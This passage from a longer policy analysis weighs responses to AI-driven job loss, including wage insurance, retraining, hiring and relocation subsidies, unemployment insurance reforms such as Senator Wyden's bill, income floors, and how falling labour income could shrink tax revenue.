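The letter names no measure for people who lose their jobs, but Brynjolfsson mentioned wage insurance and job training at the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's event three weeks later. Others have proposed both in more detail, along with tax credits for firms that keep their staff, help with moving house and subsidies for hiring young people. Wage insurance and training have the most evidence behind them, though nearly all of it concerns workers who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI.

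### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference between the old wage and a lower new one:

yearly payment = s × (old pay − new pay)

Here s is the share of the gap that the government covers. The rules also cap the payments and set a time limit. People who are still out of work receive nothing, which is the main difference from unemployment benefits.

The United States had a small programme of this kind until 2022, as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. For most of the time it ran, it covered half the gap between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. Workers had to be at least 50 and earn no more than $50,000 in the new job.

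Suppose a 55-year-old woman earned $48,000 in a factory's accounts office and finds a new job at $34,000. She receives half of the $14,000 gap, or $7,000 a year, which brings her income to $41,000. After about 17 months she reaches the cap, and her income drops to $34,000. If she had found a job at $44,000 instead, she would have received $2,000 a year.

Economists expect people to accept offers they would otherwise refuse, because the payment is larger when the new job is worse. They also expect people to search harder, since any offer is worth more. Both should shorten unemployment, which matters because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time. The risk is that people settle for bad jobs and are still in them when the payments stop.

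### The American evidence

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) provides the best evidence for wage insurance. It uses government earnings records from 2007 to 2014 to track 76,500 people who had lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. Only people who are at least 50 when they lose their jobs can count on wage insurance, so the paper compares those who lost jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so any sudden jump in employment at 50 is probably due to the programme.

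The rules for disability insurance also change at about that age, which may draw some people out of work. To account for this, Hyman and his co-authors looked for the same jump among workers whose firms had applied unsuccessfully for trade assistance. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance, so the researchers subtracted the result for this group from the first one.

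They found that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 (about 26 percent) more in total, not counting the subsidy. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner, and wages in the new jobs were no lower.

Supporters of wage insurance had also hoped it would help people move into growing industries, but Hyman and colleagues found no sign of this. Most of the displaced workers changed industry, but those with wage insurance were no more likely to do so than those without it. This could be a weakness if AI spreads quickly, because a tax preparer who gets back to work sooner may only have moved to another job that AI is about to change.

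The programme also appears to have paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that it cost about $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration for each eligible worker. The government gained $10,818 per eligible worker from higher income tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, leaving it roughly $7,700 ahead. The average recipient claimed about $5,600, but only 53 percent of workers in one survey knew that the programme existed.

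Slightly over half of that gain came from savings on unemployment benefits, which people in the trade programme could draw for up to three years while they trained. Most American states pay these benefits for 26 weeks, so a general programme would save less. The extra income tax would still have covered the cost. In a simulation, shortening the benefits to 26 weeks reduced the effect of wage insurance on time out of work by at most 6.7 percent.

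The same simulation predicts that wage insurance would bring people back to work six or seven weeks sooner, about half the effect the researchers measured. The difference is within the margin of error, but the true effect may be smaller than the measured one.

The effects of a much larger programme are also unclear. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, and employers did not know who they were. In *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the researchers warn that employers might offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would receive subsidies. For example, if everyone who applied for a $40,000 job had previously earned $50,000, an employer could cut the offer to $38,000 and each applicant would lose only $1,000 a year, because the government would pay the other $1,000.

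The old rules would also exclude many of the people who worry most about AI. A programmer whose salary fell from $130,000 to $80,000 would get nothing, because the new salary is above the $50,000 limit. A graduate who never found a first job would get nothing under any version, since they have no old wage to compare with.

### Why Canada and Germany had weaker results

Canada tested wage insurance in a randomised trial in the mid-1990s, which in principle gives stronger evidence than comparing workers on either side of an age limit. Voyer (2010), in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*, reports that his organisation enrolled 8,144 displaced workers in five places and offered the supplement to a random half of them. It covered 75 percent of the gap between a worker's old and new earnings, up to C$250 a week.

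The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points, but it hardly changed how long people drew unemployment benefits. Fifteen months after the start, the group that got the offer earned 4.6 percent less on average than the control group. Voyer suspects that a few people took worse jobs than they would otherwise have accepted. The government lost C$1,340 per person offered the supplement, before counting income tax on the supplements.

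Germany had a national scheme from 2003 to 2011, but few people used it. Everyone who qualified was entitled to the money, so researchers could not withhold it from a control group. Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan instead sent brochures about the scheme to a random selection of eligible men (*Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, 2016).

The brochures raised awareness by about 20 percentage points. More men aged 50 to 54 claimed the subsidy, but no more of them found work, so the extra money went to people who would have taken the jobs anyway. Men aged 55 to 59 became about 4 points more likely to find a new job in the medium run. That is a fairly large effect, given that most recipients either already knew about the scheme or didn't notice the brochure. However, van den Berg and colleagues' estimate of the effect of knowing about the scheme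 was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Trade-displaced workers aged 50 or over | Workers with at least three years of continuous employment | Unemployed people aged 50 or over |
| Share of the pay gap covered | 50% | 75% | 50% of the gap in take-home pay, then 30% in the second year |
| Main hurdle | New pay of no more than $50,000 | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Application before starting the job |
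| Measured effect on employment | Up 8 to 17 points in the first two years | Full-time work up 4.4 points in the first six months | Up about 4 points for men aged 55 to 59 who were sent a brochure |

Hyman and colleagues think the rules explain much of the difference. Six in ten people in the Canadian trial did not find a job within the 26-week deadline, and only two in ten ever received a payment. In the American programme, more than 30 percent of the eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks. An earlier American pilot had the same deadline, and few people claimed payments there either. In Germany, anyone who heard about the scheme after starting a new job was too late.

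This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Few people knew about the American pilot, and it made people choose between wage insurance and training, so the deadline may not have been its main problem.

Voyer adds that a supplement can do little where few jobs are available. The American results suggest that this is not the main explanation, because they cover the recession that began in 2007 and were no weaker where unemployment was high.

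The comparison groups also differed. American workers just under 50 could get long unemployment benefits only if they trained, and people in training are usually not working. Some of the jump at 50 may therefore come from people skipping the training. In Canada, people in the control group had ordinary unemployment benefits, which gave them less reason to stay out of work.

The Canadian supplement helped its recipients, paying them an average of C$8,705 over 64 weeks of work. Voyer concludes that such a scheme can compensate workers who bear an unfair share of the cost of economic change, but that a government should not expect it to save money. A legislature that wanted to compensate workers could support wage insurance even if it did not repeat the savings seen in the United States.

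### What retraining has achieved

Governments have much more experience with training, and the results are mixed. In its framework, Anthropic cites a randomised evaluation of programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal training law of the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites either to the programmes or to a control group. The programmes raised adults' earnings modestly but did not raise young people's.

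Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered training. *Adjusting to Automation*, by Meyers and Besanko, reports that only 37 percent of the people the program trained found work in the occupation they had trained for. The training may also have helped people who found other work, since a course in bookkeeping can help someone get a job as an office manager. Hyman estimated in an earlier study that the training produced $2.70 in benefits for every dollar it cost the government, which is good for adult training.

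It is unclear whether wage insurance does better than training in the long run. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, used records from Virginia and found that the two might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. This fits the later national study, in which workers without wage insurance had caught up in employment after four years. Most of the advantage of wage insurance comes from the money people earned by returning to work sooner.

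Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report on policies for AI and work, blames the American system for many of the disappointing results. The United States spends a small share of its GDP on training, and most of its education subsidies go to universities, mainly for teenagers and young adults. Public training programmes seldom respond to what employers need. Tom Perez, a former labor secretary, popularised the term "train and pray" for this approach.

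Programmes that start with employers have done better. The best-known example is WorkAdvance, which ran in New York, Tulsa and north-east Ohio. Its four training providers found out which jobs local employers were struggling to fill. They then screened applicants, trained them for those jobs, helped them get hired and stayed in touch afterwards. About 2,500 people passed the screening, and a lottery decided which of them could join.

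Lawrence Katz and colleagues, whose work Anthropic also cites, reviewed WorkAdvance and several similar trials. They found that the programmes raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent after training. The gains came largely from moving people into better-paid occupations, not only from getting more of them into work.

Most participants in these trials were low-wage workers whom the providers had chosen as likely to finish. A 30 percent raise matters a lot to someone earning $20,000 a year. It would do less for an accountant whose pay has fallen from $90,000 to $45,000, and nobody knows whether accountants would gain as much from a short course. Expanding the programs might also lower the success rate, because providers would have to accept people they now turn away and find many more employers with vacancies.

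Anthropic proposes federal grants for this kind of training. Brookings reports that Gina Raimondo, who signed the letter, argued separately in the *New York Times* for a similar shift towards programmes that the government judges by their results.

### If AI also shrinks the new jobs

WorkAdvance's largest gains were at Per Scholas, a New York provider that trained people for entry-level jobs in computer support. AI systems can now answer many of the routine questions that these workers used to handle. A programme that worked very well in the 2010s might therefore train people today for an occupation that is about to shrink.

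A short course is less risky than a long one when AI may eliminate the occupation it prepares people for. In a hypothetical example, a sixteen-week course costs $10,000, including the wages the student gives up, and raises pay by $5,000 a year. A two-year degree costs $60,000 and raises pay by $12,000 a year. If both occupations last, the degree is eventually worth more. But if AI eliminates both four years after training starts, the course will have brought in about $18,500, nearly twice its cost, while the degree will have brought in $24,000, less than half its cost.

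Training providers can also train people for occupations that AI is less likely to take over. Brookings suggests skilled nursing and the building trades, which already have too few workers. This would help many people, but a 55-year-old insurance clerk may not be able to work on a roof. If hundreds of thousands of people entered the same trade, its wages would probably fall.

Training gives workers new skills but creates few jobs by itself. If 100 people apply for 80 jobs, a course may help one applicant get ahead of another, but 20 people will still be out of work. Similarly, when wage insurance helps one person accept a job sooner, somebody else may lose the chance of that job. This is a small problem in a healthy labour market, where employers create new positions as more people look for work, but it would be a serious one if AI reduced the total demand for labour.

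Anthropic accepts this, writing that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving "may fail to deliver" stable full employment. The case for both measures is therefore strongest if AI displaces workers from particular occupations while employers keep hiring in others.

In that milder case, wage insurance has one advantage over training: no official has to predict which occupations will last. The worker finds a job first, and the government then pays according to the wage. But the payments end after two years. About 44 percent of the Canadian recipients were still drawing the supplement when it expired, so many were still earning less than before they lost their jobs.

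### Tax credits for keeping staff

Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their existing workers into substantially different roles. For instance, an insurer that bought an AI system to process claims might retrain its claims handlers to advise customers on preventing floods and fires. The workers would keep their income, and the insurer would retain staff who know its business.

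Anthropic also lists the risks. Research on wage subsidies in recessions suggests that they can save jobs but also keep unproductive firms alive. Fraud is another risk, and the company cites a pandemic relief programme that attracted a lot of it. Tax officials would have to decide whether a claims handler with a new title was doing a substantially different job.

A more basic problem is that firms would claim the retention credit for people they intended to keep anyway. This could be common, since the gap in the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied came from firms hiring less rather than from more workers leaving. The credit would also do little for people no firm had hired.

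Some states are considering penalties instead of rewards. Brookings reports that New York lawmakers have introduced several bills that would tax companies that replace workers, or deny those companies subsidies. These penalties would cost the government less than a credit, but officials would again have to establish why a job disappeared.

### Incentives to hire young people

Subsidies for hiring young workers would more directly address the problem that appears in the payroll records. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution has suggested them, along with wage insurance, according to a Platformer article. The article does not identify her as a signatory of the letter.

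The cost of a hiring subsidy per new job depends on how many of the hires firms would have made anyway. Suppose the government pays firms $5,000 for each person under 25 they hire. A firm that would have hired eight now hires ten and collects $50,000. The government has paid $25,000 for each of the two additional hires. Even those two may not raise total employment, if the firm hired two 24-year-olds instead of two 27-year-olds.

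The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects to targeting help at any group before it is clear who needs it. It says Congress might have subsidised radiologists needlessly if it had believed Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace them. It warns that a government could likewise decide to help people at the start of their careers and then find that mid-career workers needed it more.

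The comparison with radiologists is not quite fair, because the evidence of a hiring gap is stronger than a single forecast. But researchers still disagree about whether AI caused the gap, and a subsidy might not close it. If AI can do a junior analyst's work for a few hundred dollars a year, few employers will hire a person to do it for a $5,000 subsidy. The subsidy could work better where a firm wants to train future senior staff but worries that the trainees will leave for a competitor.

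### Help with moving

Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labour economist, has called for the government to pay for workers to relocate when they lose their jobs. Platformer, which reports her proposal, does not identify her as a signatory of the letter. Anthropic includes relocation assistance among its measures for industries that AI hits especially hard, and would also let people use their capital accounts to relocate.

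Displaced workers often don't want to move. In focus groups during the Canadian trial, nearly all of them said that relocating was not an option. Wage insurance did not lead Americans to move more often either. A grant can pay for moving costs and a deposit on a flat, but the worker's spouse may still need a new job, and the family may lose the help of a grandmother who looks after the children.

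Relocation might also help workers displaced by AI less than it helped those displaced by factory closures. When a steelworks shuts, there may be plenty of work in a city 200 miles away, but if AI reduces demand for junior programmers everywhere, moving from Denver to Austin will not help much. The grants would be more useful to people who had retrained for an occupation with shortages in particular places, such as nursing.

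### What legislators could pass now

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026 by the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Proposals have become more common. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, includes federal wage insurance for older workers who take lower-paid jobs because of AI. The economist Robert Litan, who has proposed wage insurance since the 1980s, has worked out the costs of a related idea in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills to create a right to retraining, but a federal version from before the pandemic is not advancing.

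Congress could legislate wage insurance for workers over 50 now by reusing the rules of the old trade programme, with a higher limit on new earnings so that more office workers qualify. At the old cost of about $3,100 for each eligible worker, covering a million people would cost $3.1 billion before any savings, and more if the limits rose. The Canadian and German results suggest that the programme should not set short deadlines or require people to apply in advance. Benefit offices should also tell people about the programme as soon as they file a claim, since nearly half of those surveyed about the American programme had never heard of it.

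Congress should not adopt Third Way's requirement that AI caused the loss of pay. A worker who has lost $14,000 a year needs the same help whatever the cause. The cause would also be hard to establish. Investigators for the trade programme had to rely heavily on their own judgment to separate the effects of imports from those of automation, and they approved about 61 percent of petitions over its history. Separating the effects of AI from those of a weak economy or a bad manager would be at least as hard.

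Grants for employer-linked training programmes are also ready to introduce, if they start small and depend on results. The government could renew a provider's funding only if its graduates earned more than similar people who had not taken the course. This would quickly identify courses that prepare people for occupations where AI is reducing vacancies. Career counselling and help with job searches could expand at the same time. Anthropic cites evidence that they raise earnings modestly, and they do not commit anyone to a particular occupation.

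The other measures need trials first. Nobody has good evidence on retention credits for firms that adopt AI, and the effect of youth-hiring subsidies would depend on how many jobs they added. Relocation grants might help a minority of workers a great deal, but officials do not know how to identify them. Wage insurance for people in their thirties is also uncertain, because the American results apply to people who lost their jobs at about 50. Younger workers have more working years left, so they could gain more from entering a new industry but also lose more by accepting a poor job too quickly.

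A government could test all four by offering them to randomly chosen workers or firms, as Canada did with its supplement. The Canadian researchers spent 12 months enrolling people and measured the results 15 months after each person joined. On the same schedule, a trial that began in spring 2027 would have its first full results in summer 2029.

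## Unemployment benefits and income support

The letter does not mention unemployment insurance, jobseekers' payments or a basic income. The proposals for income support come from senators, research groups and Anthropic. In the United States, people who are retraining or looking for work rely mainly on unemployment insurance, which pays time-limited benefits to people who have lost a job and worked enough to qualify.

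### How the system works now

Each state runs its own programme under federal rules. Applicants must have lost their job through no fault of their own and earned enough over a recent period of about a year. They must also be able to work and keep looking for a job. People who resign usually get nothing unless the state accepts their reason.

Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks and replace about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a weekly maximum. In 2025 the maximum was $275 in Florida and more than $1,000 in Massachusetts. A programmer who had earned $2,000 a week would have received about 14 percent of that in Florida, for as few as 12 weeks.

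When unemployment is high, a joint federal and state programme called *Extended Benefits* provides extra weeks of unemployment benefits. Every state must use a trigger based on the *insured unemployment rate*, roughly the share of workers drawing benefits. A state pays up to 13 extra weeks when that rate reaches 5 percent and is at least 20 percent higher than at the same time of year in the two previous years.

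States may also adopt a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which includes jobless people who get no benefits. This trigger adds 13 weeks of benefits at 6.5 percent, or 20 at 8 percent, as long as the rate is at least 10 percent higher than it was one or two years earlier. States pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives them a reason not to adopt it.

Anthropic criticises the triggers for starting late and unevenly, and notes that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of them.

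### Where AI displacement would strain it

A graduate who has never had a job cannot claim unemployment benefits, because they have no past earnings to insure. This is a serious gap, since Brynjolfsson and his colleagues traced the shortfall of young workers in jobs exposed to AI to weaker hiring.

Even a graduate who finds work may not qualify for benefits if she soon loses her job. States normally ignore the most recent complete quarter when they add up a person's earnings. If a firm hires a graduate in January and dismisses her in August, only her pay from January to March counts, and many states require earnings in at least two quarters. Some states make an exception for people in her position.

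Self-employed people usually aren't covered by unemployment insurance either. If AI pushes more office workers into freelancing, fewer of them will have benefits when they lose clients. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment, which suggests the system is already failing to reach many newly unemployed people.

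Twenty-six weeks of unemployment benefits may be enough for an accountant who moves to another firm, but not for one whose search takes longer because every firm needs fewer accountants and she has to change occupations.

State computer systems could also fail under a sudden rush of claims, as they did in 2020. New claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million when the pandemic closed workplaces, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for better benefits. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. NELP says it was too late for sweeping reform once claims surged, so Congress added three temporary programmes to cover people outside the regular system, provide extra weeks of benefits and increase payments.

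Anthropic reports that many states ran their benefits on old systems that took months to put the emergency extensions into effect, and that states made billions of dollars in improper payments. Congress added a flat $600 a week to every benefit, partly because many states could not quickly reprogram their systems to pay each person a higher percentage of their old wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned.

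AI would probably displace workers more slowly than the pandemic did, which would give state unemployment offices more time. But if the states still had the same software, Congress could not count on an extension of benefits reaching people promptly.

### Senator Wyden's bill

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, unveiled the main current proposal on 23 October 2026. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes it as draft legislation and names the Democrats Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. NELP and other groups have endorsed it.

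The draft, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would set minimum standards for every state by January 2028. Regular benefits would last at least 26 weeks. The weekly amount would be the smaller of the state's maximum and this:

weekly benefit = 75% × (earnings in the worker's best recent quarter) ÷ 13

Each state's maximum payment would have to be at least two-thirds of its average weekly wage. States would also have to count the most recent complete quarter if a worker could not qualify without it, which would help the graduate dismissed in August. People looking for part-time work could claim benefits if they wanted at least 20 hours a week, or half their usual hours if that was less.

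Wyden proposes a *jobseeker's allowance* for people still outside the regular system, including gig workers. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office describes an earlier version of the bill, under which the federal government would have paid the full allowance of $250 a week, normally for 26 weeks. New graduates and self-employed people could have claimed it while they looked for work. When unemployment was above 7.5 percent, people with a documented history of self-employment could also have received a supplement that brought the total to roughly 75 percent of their former earnings.

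The 2025 version also had a more generous set of triggers for Extended Benefits:

| Unemployment, three-month average | Extra weeks now, if the state has adopted the optional trigger | Extra weeks in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0 | 13 |
| 6.5% | 13 | 26 |
| 7.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 8.5% | 20 | 52 |

Two news reports describe the new bill's maximum differently, as 52 weeks in total. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that the bill would double benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) compared the 52 weeks, payable at 8.5 percent unemployment, with the present limit of 26. The 2025 version added the 52 weeks to the 26 regular ones, for a total of 78. The new bill also handles extended weeks separately from regular ones, so Wyden may intend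 a total of 78.

The part of the bill most directly about AI is a programme of "Transition Wages" for displaced workers who retrain. Blake mentions up to 26 additional weeks of support and also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before the bill, calls for higher and longer-lasting benefits for everyone who loses a job. It warns that a separate unemployment programme for workers displaced by AI would need eligibility rules that are hard to write, and would depend on Congress renewing it. Wyden's minimum standards avoid both problems because they apply whatever the reason for the job loss and have no expiry date.

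In October, Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. Like the bills on AI data, it will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it by then.

### One worker, from 5 to 9 percent

An invented case shows the difference. A paralegal who earns $1,000 a week loses her job in January 2028, when unemployment in her state is 5 percent, as it has been for two years. The state's three-month average rate then rises to 6 percent in April, 7 in July, 8 in October and 9 the following January. She looks for work throughout and finds none.

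Her state now replaces half of wages, up to $500 a week, for 26 weeks. The average weekly wage in the state is $1,200, so the bill would require a maximum of at least $800 a week, and she would get $750 under the formula.

Her regular benefits end in late June under either set of rules. If her state uses only the compulsory trigger and the insured rate peaks at 4 percent, she gets nothing more. If it has adopted the optional trigger, she gets 13 more weeks from July and another 7 from October, when the average reaches 8 percent. Her benefits then run out in mid-November, while unemployment is still rising.

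| Rules | Weekly benefit | Weeks paid | Last payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, compulsory trigger only | $500 | 26 | Late June 2028 | $13,000 |
| Present, with optional trigger | $500 | 46 | Mid-November 2028 | $23,000 |
| Bill, if 52 weeks is the total | $750 | 52 | End of December 2028 | $39,000 |
| Bill, if the 52 weeks follow the regular 26 | $750 | 78 | End of June 2029 | $58,500 |

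The example leaves out the weeks it takes to publish the unemployment rate. Under present rules, that delay could leave her without money for part of the summer. The delay would matter less with the 2025 triggers, because the first would have started in February, long before she needed it.

Under current rules, her nephew, who leaves college in June 2028 and finds no job, would get nothing. The 2025 version of the jobseeker's allowance would have paid him $6,500 over 26 weeks, with payments lasting longer as unemployment rose.

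### Whether longer benefits discourage job search

A paralegal with 78 weeks of benefits could afford to turn down a job she would have taken if her benefits ended after 26 weeks. Economists have long worried about this effect, and it is the main argument against longer benefits apart from their cost.

Anthropic concludes that extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the Great Recession and the pandemic. One study it cites, by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, examined the Great Recession extensions, which took benefits to as many as 99 weeks. Benefits get longer when unemployment is high, so a simple comparison would make long benefits look like a cause of unemployment. To avoid this, the economists used only the extra weeks that states had paid because of errors in initial unemployment estimates, which the government later revised. They calculated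 that the extensions raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas found a larger effect in Missouri, which cut the maximum duration of benefits by 16 weeks for people who claimed after a certain date in April 2011. They compared people who claimed just before and just after that date, and found that each week of lost benefits shortened time out of work by about a quarter of a week. At that rate, 26 extra weeks of benefits would keep a claimant out of work six or seven weeks longer.

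Missouri is only one state, but unemployment there was high at the time, so a booming labour market can't explain the result. A legislature should expect longer benefits to lengthen some job searches, but neither study suggests that most claimants would wait until the money ran out to look for work.

Longer job searches also do less harm when jobs are scarce. If AI has left 100 people competing for 60 vacancies, and ten of them search less hard, employers can still fill all 60. The Trump administration has proposed a federal rule that would require claimants to do more job searches each week, as CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026) reported. If jobs were scarce, the rule would mainly produce more applications for the same vacancies.

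These costs have to be weighed against the harm to families when benefits stop. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, whom Anthropic also cites, found in bank records that households cut their spending sharply when benefits ran out, even though they could predict the date. They estimated that paying benefits for longer does about four times as much to protect families from such drops as raising the weekly amount. If Congress could afford only half of Wyden's bill, that would be a reason to choose the extra weeks over the higher replacement rate.

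### Choosing the trigger

A trigger for extending benefits during AI displacement has to work when unemployment rises and stays high. The current Extended Benefits triggers are badly suited to that because they compare a state's unemployment rate with its level in earlier years. If a state's rate stayed at 9 percent for three years, it would no longer be higher than before, and Extended Benefits would stop even though people had just as much trouble finding work. This problem arose after the Great Recession, and in late 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two.

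The 2025 bill would have removed the comparison, so that benefits depended only on the level of unemployment. It would also have let people finish the weeks they were entitled to even if unemployment fell while they were claiming.

It included a second, faster trigger that would start 13 extra weeks of benefits nationwide if the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. This would respond early to a recession but not to a slow rise in unemployment. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points a year, the rate could go from 4 to 8 percent over a decade without setting off that trigger. Extra benefits would then depend on the ordinary threshold of 5.5 percent, which the rate would reach nearly four years after the rise began.

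The Windfall Trust objects that the unemployment rate misses people who stop looking for work or never get a first job, and this objection applies to all of these triggers. The rate also misses people who work fewer hours than they want. The trust suggests that hiring and *participation*, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, might be better measures.

Young people who have never had a job count as unemployed if they are looking for one, but many may stop looking. A state with a labour force of one million and 50,000 unemployed has an unemployment rate of 5 percent. If AI then prevented 20,000 graduates from getting their first jobs, and all of them kept looking, the rate would rise to 7 percent. If 15,000 of them gave up and went back to college or lived with their parents, it would rise only to about 5.6 percent, too low to set off the present optional trigger. The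 insured rate would not rise at all, because none of the graduates could claim benefits.

The alternatives can mislead too. Participation falls as a population ages, and a trigger would have to adjust for that. Hiring falls when fewer people resign, because firms have fewer jobs to refill, and people may be staying only because they are content.

The unemployment rate is still a reasonable trigger for extra weeks of benefits, because it reflects how much competition claimants face for jobs, but it is a poor trigger for helping graduates. A permanent jobseeker's allowance would not need a trigger, so it could help the first graduates whom firms did not hire, even if nobody had noticed a trend. It would not reach those who had stopped looking for work, although $250 a week might lead some of them to keep looking.

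### If work stays scarce

Extended benefits are based on the assumption that claimants will eventually find work. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, even 78 weeks of benefits would only delay the point at which claimants lost that income.

Anthropic proposes monthly payments, which it calls basic needs relief, if unemployment reaches recession levels. The payments would also go to people new to the job market who have looked for work for some time without success. People who agreed to fill shortages in fields such as nursing, teaching or child care would receive more. Anthropic doesn't specify the amounts or how long a new entrant would have to search.

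If unemployment rose above historical peaks, Anthropic proposes extending this relief to people who cannot get enough hours. It also proposes that, as extensions grew longer, governments would move unemployment benefits away from past wages and towards a common floor. Anthropic argues that paying people in proportion to an old salary is hard to justify, on grounds of fairness or cost, once they have been out of work for years.

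Suppose an accountant receives $700 a week in benefits and a cashier $300, and the government sets the floor at $450. After a year, the government could move both payments halfway to the floor, to $575 and $375, and after two years pay each person $450. The accountant's income would fall in steps she could plan for. These figures are invented, and Anthropic proposes neither a floor nor a timetable.

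A common floor differs from a *universal basic income*, which goes to everyone whether or not they work. If the cashier found a job at $500 a week, she would lose the $450 and be $50 better off. With a basic income she would keep both, before tax. But the basic income would cost far more. Paying $450 a week to 15 million unemployed people, roughly the number at 9 percent unemployment, would cost about $350 billion a year. Paying it to all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $6.3 trillion, before taxes took some of it back. The difference in cost would shrink if most adults had no work.

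Anthropic lists universal basic income as an idea to study, not a recommendation, although the Windfall Trust summarises Anthropic's plan as payments that move towards one. The plan does describe its income floor as a "natural on-ramp" to other mechanisms. It notes that broad payments are simpler, while payments linked to job displacement are better targeted but harder to administer. Anthropic would also spend public money on care and community work so that people who wanted a job could still find one.

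In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Megan Juelfs modelled how a government seeking to maximise total well-being would distribute work and income as machines made labour less valuable. It would let people stop working, beginning with those who produced least and liked their jobs least, and support them from what the machines produced. This is the reverse of welfare rules that push the least productive people into work.

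Korinek and Juelfs also consider reasons to keep people working. Jobs provide social contact and may help keep politics stable, and some people may not realise how much they would miss working. If so, the government should encourage work as long as it has no better way to provide those things.

They conclude that if wages fell far enough, societies could avoid mass misery only by distributing income other than through jobs. That could mean benefits or widely shared ownership of capital, but they do not establish which. Because the conclusion depends on a large fall in wages, it is not a recommendation to introduce a basic income now.

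Flat payments are easier to deliver than unemployment benefits. In spring 2020 the US Treasury used tax records to send most adults up to $1,200 within weeks, although people who did not file tax returns often had to register first. Many people who had lost their jobs waited longer for their first unemployment payment.

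## Paying for support and sharing ownership

Supporting millions of unemployed people could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the letter does not say where the money should come from. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University of Virginia, have studied the problem and worry that AI could shrink the main source of tax revenue just when more people need help.

### Why revenue could fall behind the economy

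About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, as Korinek and Lockwood explain in *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of the total. Individual income tax brings in another 49 percent, and roughly four fifths of that comes from wages and pensions.

Governments usually tax income from capital, such as dividends and rising share prices, at lower rates than wages. If a company replaces staff who earned $10 million a year and the saving becomes profit, the government collects less tax on that $10 million. The table below shows the effect in an invented economy with an income of $100 billion, a 30 percent tax on labour and a 15 percent tax on capital.

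| Labour's share of income | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Capital tax rate that would keep revenue at $24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion | 15% |
| 40% | $12 billion | $9 billion | $21 billion | 20% |
| 20% | $6 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion | 22.5% |

Revenue could fall as a share of the economy and still rise in dollars. If labour's share dropped to 40 percent while the economy grew by 30 percent, the government would collect $27.3 billion. But a government that wanted benefits to keep up with average incomes would have to spend more too.

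Higher taxes on the remaining wages would not solve the problem for long. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on labour could raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If a 1 percent fall in take-home pay reduces work by half a percent (ε = 0.5), the ceiling is 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, 26 percent when the share is 30 percent, and under 10 percent when the share is 10 percent. No government would want to tax wages up to that ceiling, because doing so would require tax rates of 77 to 95 percent.

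### Six possible taxes

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, describes many alternatives, from water fees for data centres to a tax on robotaxis. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have started choosing between taxes before deciding what they want a tax to achieve. The goal matters because a tax that slows automation effectively may raise little money.

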